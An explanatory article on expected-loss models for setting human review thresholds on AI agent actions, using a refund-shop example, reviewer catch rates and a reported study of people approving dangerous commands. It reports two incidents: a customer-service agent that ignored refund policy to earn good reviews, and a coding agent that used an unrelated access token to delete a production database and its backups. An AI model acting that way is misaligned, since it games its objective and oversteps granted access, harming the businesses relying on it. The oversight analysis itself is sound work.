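# Expected-loss models for setting human review thresholds on AI agent actions

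## What is decided when an AI agent's action is held for approval?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other software or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses this definition. A chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if someone acts on it, whereas an agent that refunds the wrong customer has already sent the money. Developers can make an agent wait for a person's approval before it acts, but they must choose which actions should wait. One way to choose is with an expected-loss model, which compares the average harm from letting an action through unchecked with the cost of checking it.

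Holding an agent's action for approval is one form of human oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system.

### A refund agent's day

An imaginary online shop sells kitchen appliances and lets an AI agent handle refunds. The agent reads each customer's message, looks up the order and proposes a refund. Each proposed refund is an *agent action*, meaning one step an AI agent takes that changes something outside the conversation, such as a payment, a message or a command. Looking up the order does not count, because it changes nothing.

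A customer asks for a refund on a coffee machine. The warehouse has scanned the returned parcel and the price matches, so the system pays at once. Another customer asks for a refund on an order that the shop refunded last week, and the system refuses because a fixed rule forbids paying twice. A third customer sends a photograph of a cracked machine and wants a refund without returning the machine. No rule forbids this, but none clearly permits it, so the system holds the refund until a clerk has looked at the photograph and the customer's history and has approved or rejected the payment.

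The eleven o'clock case went through an *approval gate*, where the system holds an action until a person or an automated checker allows it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes such a gate as an ordered test. Deny rules apply first and override all others, allow rules apply next, and a person reviews any action that neither set of rules covers.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, part of the documentation for its agent-building kit, describes a fairly simple mechanism. When a tool call needs approval, the run records an interruption instead of executing the call and returns a saved state. The developer's application approves or rejects the call, and the same run resumes from where it stopped, whether minutes or days later. A developer can require approval for every call to a tool or supply a function that decides call by call. The sample function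 in OpenAI's *Human in the loop* holds any call whose subject field contains the word "refund". An expected-loss rule would replace that keyword test with a calculation.

Someone also has to decide what happens if the clerk never responds. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to fail closed, so the action does not run if the review times out. Under that policy, the refund shop would refuse any held refund that the clerk didn't review in time, and refusals cause losses too.

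### The quantities in the decision

The *error probability* (p) is the probability that a proposed action is wrong and would cause harm if executed. For the refund agent, "wrong" means that the shop did not owe the customer the money. Suppose 2% of the refunds the agent proposes are wrong.

The *loss* (L) is the harm done when the system executes a wrong action. Here L = $400, which covers the money and the staff time spent fixing the mistake. The *value* (V) is the benefit of executing a correct action, which the shop loses if the system refuses. V = $20, roughly the goodwill of a customer who would otherwise complain or shop elsewhere. So a wrong payment costs the shop twenty times as much as a wrong refusal.

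The *review cost* (c) is the cost of the reviewer's time and the delay for one action. Here c = $2, which could be $1.50 for three minutes of a clerk's time at $30 an hour and 50 cents for the customer's wait. Loss, value and review cost must all be in the same unit to be comparable.

Two more quantities describe the reviewer. The *catch rate* (d) is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops, and the *false rejection rate* (f) is the share of correct actions that the reviewer stops. Suppose the clerk reviews all 1,000 of a day's refunds, and 20 are wrong. If she stops 16 of the 20, her catch rate is 80%. If she also stops 49 of the 980 correct refunds, her false rejection rate is 5%. At $20 each, those 49 refusals cost the shop $980.

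*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) presents a framework for judging software that reads invoices and bank statements. It separates four outcomes of a review. The reviewer corrects a machine error, accepts a machine error, needlessly changes a correct output, or passes an ambiguous case to someone else. Counts of the first two give the catch rate, and the third count divided by the number of correct outputs gives the false rejection rate. The simple model has no symbol for the fourth outcome, which amounts to a second review and adds a second review cost.

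### Expected loss, and why neither default is neutral

Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. For one day at the shop:

- 1,000 refunds × 2% wrong × $400 = $8,000
- $8,000 ÷ 1,000 refunds = $8 per refund

The $8 loss per refund is an average. On a typical day, 980 refunds lose nothing and 20 lose $400 each. Because the average and the $2 cost of a review are in the same unit, the shop can compare them before it knows which refunds are bad. *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, also defines risk in terms of the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences.

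A shop that reviews nothing loses $8,000 a day on these figures. A shop that reviews everything, with a clerk who never makes a mistake, pays only the $2,000 for reviews, so it is $6,000 a day better off. If the agent improves until only one refund in a thousand is wrong, the unreviewed loss falls to $400 a day, but reviewing everything still costs $2,000, which is $1,600 more than it saves. The *review threshold* (p*) lies between these two error rates. It is the error probability above which review costs less on average than executing without review. With a perfect reviewer, it is c divided by L, or 0.5% here.

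Reviewing every action can waste time and also make the reviews themselves less careful. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face one prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic likewise warns that requiring approval for every action would add friction without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic sells agents and has an interest in light requirements, but Mitchell and colleagues, who want more support for human overseers, see the same problem.

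Whoever connects an agent and leaves it alone is choosing "review nothing" by default. According to DigitalToday, relaying a CNBC report, an IBM security executive described a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own. Știrile ProTV's *Riscurile tăcute ale inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian account of the same report, adds that the agent had learned that such approvals brought positive customer reviews and had begun to optimise for those reviews. This secondhand anecdote doesn't show how common the failure is, but it does show that p can change after launch, and a company that inspects nothing has no obvious way to notice.

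### Stakes, error probability and what a review would change

People often run three different things together when they call an action "risky". One is its stakes, meaning how much harm it would do if it were wrong (L). Another is how likely it is to be wrong (p). The third is how much a review would improve the outcome, which depends on both of these and also on whether the reviewer can see the error. The *value of a check* is the expected loss that a review prevents, minus what the review costs. Four kinds of request at the shop show how far apart these can come, if one assumes that the clerk never rejects a correct refund:

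| Request | L | p | Expected loss if unreviewed | Catch rate | Value of a $2 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refund | $400 | 2% | $8.00 | 100% | +$6.00 |
| Very large refund, return scanned by the warehouse | $5,000 | 0.01% | $0.50 | 100% | −$1.50 |
| Small delivery credit on the customer's word | $4 | 30% | $1.20 | 100% | −$0.80 |
| Refund on a receipt that may be a forgery the clerk cannot recognise | $400 | 10% | $40.00 | 0% | −$2.00 |

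The very large refund has the highest stakes and the delivery credit is the most likely to be wrong, but neither is worth a two-dollar review. The forged receipts carry the largest expected loss of the four, but a review doesn't reduce it because the clerk sees the same convincing picture the agent saw. The shop needs a different remedy, such as asking the issuer to confirm the receipt.

Published guidance relies heavily on stakes. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* recommends rating each tool as low, medium or high risk based on factors such as whether it can change data, whether its effects are reversible and how much money is involved. It lists "authorizing large refunds" among the actions that should trigger human oversight until confidence in the agent has grown. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, similarly recommends checkpoints for high-stakes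 or irreversible actions. This is sensible for a new agent, because the stakes are clear from the action itself, while estimating the probability of error requires a track record. A rule based only on stakes, however, would hold the $5,000 refund and might well let the $400 one through, when the table's numbers support doing the opposite.

The stakes rule still has some merit, because a few hundred past refunds are too few to distinguish an error probability of 0.01% from one of 0.1%. If the true probability for the very large refund were 0.1%, its expected loss would be $5 and the review would be worth the cost.

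*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), a paper on agents that act on stored memories, keeps the questions separate in its formal rule. An action may proceed only if its expected loss is under a set limit and no greater than the loss from abstaining, and the probability of a loss above that limit is small enough. A separate calculation determines whether to gather more information first, by weighing the value of the information against the burden of getting it. Human review is one way to gather such information.

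### Approval before an action and inspection after it

A clerk can inspect a refund before the money goes out or a week later. The work is much the same, but by then some of the money may be unrecoverable. Suppose the shop gets back a quarter of each loss when it finds a mistaken refund afterwards. Inspecting all 1,000 refunds late then recovers $2,000 of the $8,000 in losses. No customer has to wait, so the only cost is $1,500 for the clerk's time, and the shop comes out $500 ahead, compared with $6,000 for approval beforehand. If the shop could recover every dollar, late inspection would be better, leaving it $6,500 ahead, because it avoids the cost of the delay.

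Much therefore depends on whether the action can be reversed. Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and classed only 0.8% of the actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's own model classified each call separately, so the figure leaves out harm that builds up over a sequence of calls. An action that is reversible in principle may also do damage before anyone reverses it.

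*How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) gives an example of an irreversible action. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a car-rental platform, ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task. It chose to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion destroyed the company's production database and its backups. Thirty hours later, the founder was still working to restore service. Reviewing the log the next morning would have explained much of what happened, but it would have done very little to recover the data.

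People oversee agents in more ways than approving actions beforehand or inspecting them afterwards. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, and found four kinds of oversight work: setting limits before the agent starts, planning with it, watching it run, and reviewing the result. A *random audit* is the inspection of a randomly chosen sample of actions that the system executed without review. The shop can use one to estimate how often its unreviewed refunds are wrong, which it cannot learn from approvals.

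### What the simple model assumes

The arithmetic so far works because it leaves things out. It rests on five assumptions, none of which holds exactly in a real shop.

1. The reviewer is perfect: d is 100% and f is zero. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, recommends slipping known errors into the approval stream and counting how many the reviewers catch, which would be pointless if anyone took perfection for granted.

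2. Review capacity is unlimited. At three minutes each, 1,000 refunds take 50 hours, or more than six clerks on eight-hour shifts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a maximum load per reviewer, beyond which the organisation must slow the system down, pause its less important agents or add reviewers.

3. Actions are independent, so that one error neither causes another nor makes it worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a small model in which every action has the same expected harm. If errors do not spread, the cheapest policy is to review all actions when that harm exceeds the review cost and none when it does not. If unreviewed errors feed into later actions, reviewing only some can be cheapest. Shared causes matter too. An average of 20 wrong refunds a day could mean about 20 every day, or 49 clean days and then one on which all 1,000 are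 wrong and the shop loses $400,000.

4. The probabilities are known. The shop needs a figure for each refund or each type of refund, since an overall 2% cannot tell the scanned parcel from the cracked machine. Those figures also need *calibration*, meaning agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the refunds marked as 5% likely to be wrong, about one in twenty should turn out wrong.

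5. Harms have a price and a finite average. A $400 refund comes with its price attached. A leaked medical record does not, and for some harms the average itself is treacherous. A *heavy-tailed loss* is one whose average is dominated by rare, very large cases, so that years of small losses say little about the next one. In the extreme case the average is infinite, and multiplying by p then gives no usable number at all.

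## When is a review worth what it costs?

The refund agent's review threshold of 0.5% comes from comparing the shop's options for a single refund. Suppose for now that the shop can either pay it at once or send it to a clerk who never makes a mistake.

- Paying at once gains V if the refund is correct and loses L if it is wrong, so the average result is (1 − p)V − pL.
- The perfect clerk passes every correct refund and stops every wrong one, so the average result of a review is (1 − p)V − c.
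- Review therefore beats immediate payment by pL − c.

V drops out because a customer with a valid claim gets the money either way. The value of a check is therefore pL − c, which is $8 − $2 = $6 for an ordinary refund. This value is positive whenever p is greater than c/L, so c/L is the threshold for review.

A threshold of 0.5% means one wrong refund in 200. Reviewing 200 refunds costs $400, the same as one wrong refund, so the shop breaks even at that error rate. Making the wrong choice about whether to review costs little when p is close to the threshold. If p is 0.6% and the shop skips the review, it loses an average of 40 cents more than if it had paid for one. A rough estimate of c/L is therefore good enough, unless a great many refunds are near the threshold.

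### The same rule in character readers and language models

The rule is much older than AI agents. It comes from work on machines that read printed characters, where Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings and looked for the best recognition system under those weights. He returned to the problem in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), a paper that Agrawala (1977), in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprinted. The machine in that paper may decline to name a character and pass it on for a rescan or "manual inspection". The best policy is to reject a character whenever the machine's top guess has a probability below 1 − t, where

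t = (cost of a rejection − cost of a correct reading) ÷ (cost of an error − cost of a correct reading).

If a correct reading costs nothing, the threshold t is the cost of an inspection divided by the cost of an error, or c/L. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow's 1970 paper with this cost-based model, although Chow refers readers to his 1957 paper for the proof.

In the 1970 paper, Chow added a proof that t is the rate at which extra inspections remove errors at the margin. With t at 0.5%, the last 200 characters sent for inspection contain about one error. The first 200 contain many more, because the machine sends its most doubtful characters first, so each further cut in the error rate takes more inspections than the one before. He also proved that the share of all characters that the machine misreads can never exceed t. At the shop, if the stated probabilities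 are right, wrong payments could make up at most 0.5% of all refunds.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply the same reasoning to agents built on language models. Their agent makes a yes-or-no prediction, estimates how likely it is to be correct, and then either acts on the prediction or escalates the case to a person. Escalating costs the person's labour, a wrong action costs more than that, and a correct action costs nothing. Write q for the probability that the agent is correct. Acting then costs (1 − q)L on average and escalating costs c, so the agent should escalate when

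c < (1 − q)L, which rearranges to q < 1 − c/L.

Since q = 1 − p, this is the same condition as p > c/L. The refund agent should escalate whenever it is less than 99.5% sure. If a wrong action cost only four times as much as an escalation, the agent could act without review when it was 75% sure. This model also implicitly assumes a perfect reviewer, because it defines the right answer as whatever the human prefers.

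According to their theorem, only this threshold minimises expected cost. Strictly, this is true only if there are cases on both sides of the threshold, arbitrarily close to it. If a shop only ever saw refunds with error probabilities of 0.1% and 2%, any cutoff between those two figures would lead to the same decisions.

A companion theorem covers agents that misjudge their chance of being correct by a constant amount. An agent that overstates this chance behaves as if the threshold were lower by the same amount, and the expected cost grows with the size of the bias in either direction. Even a small bias matters for the refund agent. If it is overconfident by one percentage point, it pays refunds with error probabilities of up to 1.5%, where skipping a $2 review exposes the shop to an expected loss of $6. If it is underconfident by one point, it never reaches 99.5% and escalates everything.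 Both theorems treat the costs as fixed and known, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju list as a limitation. In their experiments, the models' actual thresholds differed widely, even within one model family.

### Adding refusal

The shop can also refuse a refund outright. Refusal yields 0 whether or not the claim is valid, because the shop pays nothing and gains no goodwill. Review is better than refusal when (1 − p)V − c > 0, or equivalently when p < 1 − c/V. With V = $20 and c = $2, that limit is 90%, so review is the best of the three options for any p between 0.5% and 90%.

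| Error probability | Pay at once | Review | Refuse | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $19.58 | $17.98 | $0 | Pay |
| 0.5% | $17.90 | $17.90 | $0 | Pay or review |
| 2% | $11.60 | $17.60 | $0 | Review |
| 10% | −$22.00 | $16.00 | $0 | Review |
| 50% | −$190.00 | $8.00 | $0 | Review |
| 90% | −$358.00 | $0.00 | $0 | Review or refuse |
| 95% | −$379.00 | −$1.00 | $0 | Refuse |

The upper limit looks surprisingly high. It doesn't depend on L, because a perfect review and a refusal both avoid paying $400 on an invalid claim. A review improves on a refusal only by finding valid claims. When 90% of claims are invalid, the clerk has to review ten refunds on average, at a total cost of $20, to find one valid claim and keep $20 worth of customer goodwill.

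The option to refuse also changes what a check is worth, because the check should be compared with what the shop would do without a clerk. In that case, the shop should pay when (1 − p)V exceeds pL, and refuse otherwise. The two amounts are equal at p = V/(V + L), or 4.76%. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general principle for classifying cases, which is to choose the class with the lowest expected cost, using the probability for each case.

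The value of a check is then the smaller of pL and (1 − p)V, minus c. If p is 10%, a shop with no clerk would refuse the refund, losing nothing to fraud but giving up $18 of expected goodwill. The clerk saves that $18, so the check is worth $16. The original formula gives $40 − $2 = $38, which is too high because it counts fraud losses the shop would have avoided by refusing. Refunds also have a p of 10% when the clerk can't tell whether the receipt is forged. The shop should refuse these without a review unless the issuer confirms the receipt, because paying loses an average of $22.

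A check is worth most when the probability that a refund is bad is 4.76%, where paying and refusing have the same expected loss. There it is worth about $17, compared with $8 at a probability of 50%. Because the losses are so lopsided, the most valuable checks are on refunds that are probably fine. The common advice that an agent should ask when it is unsure can therefore mislead, since "unsure" suggests a probability close to 50%.

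The range of error probabilities in which review is best shrinks as review gets more expensive, and it disappears when c reaches LV/(L + V). For the refund agent, that limit is about $19. If a review cost more, the shop should never use it, whatever the error probability. Chow's machine has a similar limit when it chooses between two characters and both kinds of mistake cost the same. Rejecting is then never worthwhile if an inspection costs more than half as much as an error.

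The calculation works only if the manager counts each dollar once. Elkan shows how to avoid economically incoherent cost tables, which a refund shop could draw up without noticing. Suppose the manager counts the $20 of goodwill as a gain when the shop pays a valid claim and also as a loss when it refuses one. The difference between paying and refusing a valid claim then doubles from $20 to $40. This raises the upper limit from 90% to 95%, so the clerk spends time reviewing claims that the shop should have refused outright.

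### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's incoming email and helped put meetings in the calendar. A text classifier, trained at first on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. LookOut then opened the calendar, asked the user, or did nothing, whichever had the highest expected utility.

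Horvitz plotted the expected utility of each option as a straight line against the probability that the user wants the action. Acting is excellent if the user wants the action and bad otherwise. Asking is slightly worse than acting when the user wants the action, because it interrupts them, but much better when they don't. The lines cross at two thresholds. With the shop's figures, the agent should pay when it is more than 99.5% sure that a refund is correct, ask a clerk when it is between 10% and 99.5% sure, and refuse below 10%. These are the limits in the table subtracted from 100%. In his April 1999 patent filing for Microsoft, Horvitz distinguished automatic action from "suggested action with user approval", which is effectively an approval gate.

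He also let the thresholds vary with the situation. An unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should require a higher probability before it acts. It can act at a lower probability when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm. The refund shop's thresholds change in December, when the clerk's queue is long. If the customer's wait costs $4 instead of 50 cents, c rises to $5.50, and review is best only between about 1.4% and 72.5%. The shop should then skip review for some refunds it would have checked in March, paying some of them and refusing the rest.

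LookOut's users could set the two thresholds directly instead of specifying utilities. Horvitz points out that a threshold chosen this way still implies a set of utilities, even if nobody has thought about them. Dividing c by the cutoff gives the loss it implies, which is a quick way to check a cutoff picked by feel. If a manager sends refunds to a $2 review only when p is above 5%, the implied loss from a wrong refund is $40. If the actual loss is $400, the cutoff is ten times too high.

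### Why one confidence cutoff fails

The review threshold, c/L, changes with L, so no single confidence level works for both small and large refunds. This rules out a fixed rule such as "ask a person whenever the agent is less than 95% confident", though one would make many approval systems simpler to run. When a wrong refund would cost $5, the threshold is $2 ÷ $5, or 40%, so the shop should pay without review as long as the agent is at least 60% confident. When it would cost $4,000, the threshold is 0.05%, and the agent has to be 99.95% confident.

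Suppose that in one day the agent proposes 500 refunds of $5, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, and 100 refunds of $4,000, each with a 0.4% chance. The clerk who reviews them makes no mistakes, and each review costs $2.

| Policy | Review cost | Expected loss from wrong payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review when p exceeds 0.5% | $1,000 | $1,600 | $2,600 |
| Review nothing | $0 | $1,650 | $1,650 |
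| Review everything | $1,200 | $0 | $1,200 |
| Review when pL exceeds $2 | $200 | $50 | $250 |

The 0.5% cutoff was right for $400 refunds, but here it does worse than no review. It sends the clerk 500 small refunds with an expected loss of 10 cents each and lets through 100 large ones with an expected loss of $16 each. Adjusting the cutoff doesn't help much because the small refunds have the higher error probability, so any cutoff that catches the large ones also catches the small ones. The best single cutoff on p sends everything to review, at nearly five times the cost of the last policy.

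A single cutoff works if the shop applies it to expected loss instead of confidence. Review is then worthwhile whenever pL exceeds $2, whatever the size of the refund. This assumes that every review costs the same. If a careful look at a $4,000 refund takes fifteen minutes, the review cost c is $8, counting the clerk's wage and the customer's wait, and the threshold for p on that refund rises from 0.05% to 0.2%.

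In many fields, the cost of a mistake varies from case to case just as the probability does, and a system often has to estimate both. Elkan (2001) made this point in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, a mailing-list reply that presented his work with Bianca Zadrozny. A developer who has worked hard on the agent's confidence scores may still have no estimate of what each mistake would cost.

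Varying losses also make those scores harder to test. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) compares formulas for combining two probability estimates of the same claim. Given estimates of 0.3 and 0.8, the formulas returned anything from 0.55 to 0.86, and four of them led to the same decision at a cutoff of 50%. A test that counts correct decisions at 50% would miss the difference. But the difference would matter to the shop on a $5 refund, where the agent needs to be 60% confident. The agent would pay the refund at a score of 0.86 but send it to the clerk at 0.55.

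### Checks that cannot change the decision

A review produces information, which is valuable to a decision only if it might change the choice. Ronald Howard showed how to calculate that value in *Information Value Theory* (1966). One works out the average result of choosing now and the average result of choosing after learning the answer. The difference is the most one should pay for the answer.

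Howard's example is a firm bidding for a contract. The firm doesn't know its own cost, which could be anything from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which could be anything from 0 to 2. If the units are millions of dollars, learning the lowest rival bid in advance raises the firm's expected profit by about $281,000, while learning its own cost raises it by only about $10,000. Knowing its cost barely improves the firm's bid, but if it knows the lowest rival bid, it knows exactly how high it can bid and still win.

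In this section, the value of a check is Howard's quantity, the expected gain from knowing the truth before deciding, minus the review cost. At p = 2%, a shop without a clerk would pay every refund and gain $11.60 on average. If it knew which refunds were valid, it would pay only those 98% and gain $19.60 on average. The difference is $8 and the clerk's review costs $2, so the check is worth $6.

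Suppose the clerk is on holiday and the shop must either pay or refuse. The shop could buy an automatic lookup of each customer's history. In a third of cases the lookup raises the error probability p from 2% to 4%, and in the rest it lowers it to 1%. The lookup is informative, but it is worth nothing here because the shop pays whenever p is below 4.76% and so would pay after either result.

A different lookup finds a warning sign in one case out of ten. The error probability is 11% in those cases and 1% in the others, so the average is still 2%. After a warning, the shop refuses the refund and avoids an average loss of $26.20. Since this happens in one case out of ten, the lookup is worth $2.62 per refund.

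Approval gates can fail in the same way. If the system automatically pays any held refund after an hour and the clerk's queue is two hours long, she reviews the refund after the money has gone. If the shop's policy requires it to pay every claim under $50, it will pay a $30 claim whatever she finds. In both cases pL may be well above c, so a review will look worthwhile under the formula, which assumes that the clerk stops every wrong refund she finds. Before adding any check, the shop should first establish what it would do differently after a bad result.

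A check that doesn't help with the current refund might still help with later ones. If the clerk learns that a whole type of refund is usually wrong, the shop can change how it handles that type. Random audits depend on this kind of learning. The current refund alone doesn't justify spending $2 on such a check, so the calculation has to include the later decisions.

Free information can't worsen the expected result for someone with definite probabilities, because they can always ignore it. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) show that under ambiguity, when the decision-maker has no well-specified probabilities, information can have negative value, depending on the person's attitude to ambiguity. The more ordinary risk for the shop is paying $2 for a worthless review.

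Clerks also make mistakes, and the ratio c/L doesn't account for how accurate they are. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a criterion for deciding whether a person or an automated system should handle a failure-detection task. It requires the probabilities of a miss and a false alarm for each, the prior probability of a failure, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions. Under that criterion, the automated system can be the better choice even when the person's wages are left out.

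## How does a reviewer who misses errors change the threshold?

A clerk can make two kinds of mistake, so the calculation needs her catch rate d and her false rejection rate f. Each review then ends in one of four ways:

- The refund is correct and she passes it, with probability (1 − p)(1 − f). The shop gains V.
- The refund is correct and she rejects it, with probability (1 − p)f. The shop gains nothing.
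- The refund is wrong and she stops it, with probability pd. The shop loses nothing.
- The refund is wrong and she misses it, with probability p(1 − d). The shop loses L.

Adding these up and subtracting the review cost gives an average result of (1 − p)(1 − f)V − p(1 − d)L − c. Paying at once still gives (1 − p)V − pL. Review therefore beats immediate payment by

pdL − (1 − p)fV − c,

which is the fraud she prevents, minus the goodwill she destroys, minus the cost of her time and the delay. Setting this to zero and solving for p gives the general review threshold:

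p* = (c + fV) ÷ (dL + fV).

With a perfect reviewer, the threshold is c/L again. If the reviewer misses some errors but never rejects a correct refund, the threshold is c/(dL), so halving the catch rate d doubles it. For a clerk who stops 80% of wrong refunds and 5% of correct ones, the threshold is $3 ÷ $321, or 0.93%. Her false rejections account for more of the rise from the perfect reviewer's 0.5% than her misses do, because nearly all refunds with such low error probabilities are correct.

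The upper limit changes too. Review is better than refusal when p is below ((1 − f)V − c) ÷ ((1 − f)V + (1 − d)L).

| Catch rate | False rejection rate | Pay at once | Review | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | below 0.5% | 0.5% to 90% | above 90% |
| 89% | 0% | below 0.56% | 0.56% to 28% | above 28% |
| 80% | 5% | below 0.93% | 0.93% to 17% | above 17% |
| 13.6% | 0% | below 3.7% | 3.7% to 4.9% | above 4.9% |
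| 5% | 0% | below 4.8% | never | above 4.8% |

At a catch rate of 89%, the lower limit barely changes, but the upper limit falls from 90% to 28%. When many of the refunds in the pile are wrong, even a reviewer who misses only one error in nine lets through a lot of $400 mistakes.

At a catch rate of 5%, review beats payment only when the probability of fraud is above 10% and beats refusal only when it is below 4.5%, so review is never the best option. A reviewer is worth using only if her catch rate (d) is at least 10.5 percentage points higher than her false rejection rate (f). A check is worth most at p = 4.76%, where paying and refusing each have an expected loss of about $19. There, the reviewer reduces the expected loss by (d − f) × $19, which must exceed the $2 she costs. A clerk who rejected refunds by tossing a coin would stop half of the fraud but would be worth nothing, because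 d and f would both be 50%.

### Why a weak reviewer is also a reason to refuse

These are the three options with a clerk who catches 13.6% of wrong refunds and never rejects a correct one:

| Error probability | Pay at once | Review | Refuse | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $11.60 | $10.69 | $0 | Pay |
| 4% | $3.20 | $3.38 | $0 | Review |
| 10% | −$22.00 | −$18.56 | $0 | Refuse |
| 50% | −$190.00 | −$164.80 | $0 | Refuse |

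Even where review is best, it never beats the next option by more than 59 cents.

If the clerk catches few errors, the shop should let the agent pay some of the refunds that a perfect clerk should have reviewed, and refuse others. It should pay at once those with an error probability (p) between 0.5% and 3.7%, and refuse those between 4.9% and 90%. At p = 10%, paying whatever the weak clerk approves is nearly as bad as letting the agent pay. Whether the shop mostly automates or mostly refuses depends on how many of its refunds fall in each range.

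The shop could also restrict the action instead of refusing it, for example by capping the agent's payments at $50 until the customer returns the machine. If a wrong payment then costs $50, and customers with valid claims are just as satisfied, paying without a reviewer is better than refusing as long as the error probability is below about 29%.

Many models of review leave out reviewer error. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) uses an upper and a lower threshold but assumes that reviewers make no errors, so false positives come only from cases that the system accepts automatically. *READY or Not* (2026), which presents a method for deciding whether a company's agent is reliable enough to deploy, explicitly assumes a success rate for human review. When the researchers varied this rate and kept the evidence about the agents fixed, they found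 that the assumed rate, rather than the agents' capability, determined how much of the reliability range was attainable.

The reviewer's accuracy matters less when most of the cases she sees are wrong. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of American food-benefit payments in which 80% of the AI system's flags are real errors. When reviewers corrected only 60% of the real errors they saw, reviewing flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to the target, compared with 21 when they corrected all of them. A failed correction still took up review time, just as the clerk costs $2 whether or not she spots the fraud. But a mediocre reviewer has many more errors to find when 80% of flags are real than when 98% of the refunds she reviews are correct.

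### A catch rate or a fixed residual error

Lonkar gives a different condition for an imperfect reviewer. If q is the probability that the machine's output is correct, review has the lower expected loss when

q < 1 − r − c/L,

where r is the probability that an item is still wrong after review. In terms of error probability, the threshold is r + c/L. Lonkar treats r as a fixed number, so a reviewed item is equally likely to be wrong whether the machine was nearly certain or mostly guessing. With a catch rate, the error left after review is p(1 − d), which grows with p.

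The right version depends on what the reviewer does. If she retypes an invoice total from the image without looking at the machine's reading, she makes typing errors at her own rate, so a fixed error rate r is reasonable. Review can then do harm when the machine's error rate p is below r, because she replaces its readings with slightly less accurate ones. A clerk at an approval gate, however, can only approve or reject a refund. She can't turn a correct refund into a wrong payment, so the number of wrong payments she lets through depends on how many wrong refunds reach her.

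Lonkar's threshold can be higher or lower than the one from the catch-rate formula. Suppose the shop measures r on ordinary refunds, of which 2% are wrong, and the clerk catches 80% of the wrong ones and makes no false rejections. Then r is 0.4% and Lonkar's threshold is 0.9%, while the catch-rate formula gives 0.63%, so his rule skips some reviews that are worth having. If the clerk catches only 13.6%, r is 1.73% and Lonkar's threshold is 2.23%, while the catch-rate formula gives 3.7%. His rule then sends a refund with p = 3% to review, which costs $2 and prevents an average loss of only $1.63. The two thresholds match only if the shop measured r on refunds whose p is at the threshold. Lonkar's condition also leaves out refusal, and the paper is purely theoretical, so it contains no measured value of r.

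### A dangerous command among routine prompts

The catch rates of 13.6%, 5% and 89% come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In auto mode, a classifier, rather than the user, decides whether each of the agent's actions may go ahead.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

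Of the 1,053 testers, 143 stopped the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, although it let through 6 that the testers stopped. At the refund shop, a tester early in a session would barely be worth using, and only when the error probability is between 2.9% and 5.1%. After 50 prompts, the tester wouldn't be worth using for any refund.

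With this many testers, chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The setting raises larger doubts. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had nothing to lose from a deleted file, and people probably take more care with their own projects. On the other hand, they knew someone was evaluating them, and the command was clearly dangerous, which should have made it easier to catch than a subtle mistake. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret because Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw the command late or whether its timing was random. People who get through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start.

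Anthropic also had a commercial reason to run the study, since it was about to replace manual approval with auto mode for most of its customers. The company chose the task, the commands and the comparison, though that doesn't make the count of 143 wrong. It also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because auto mode was still optional, the people who chose it may have been doing different work, and an AI model did the grading.

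The experiment gives no false rejection rate, f, for the testers. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts, so if nearly all of those commands are safe, f is at most about 3%. With f at 3% and a catch rate of 13.6%, the shop's range for review shrinks to between 4.73% and 4.77%, which is too small to matter in practice. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This suggests that people look harder at some requests than at others, though it isn't a catch rate, since people often reject a plan when they just want something different.

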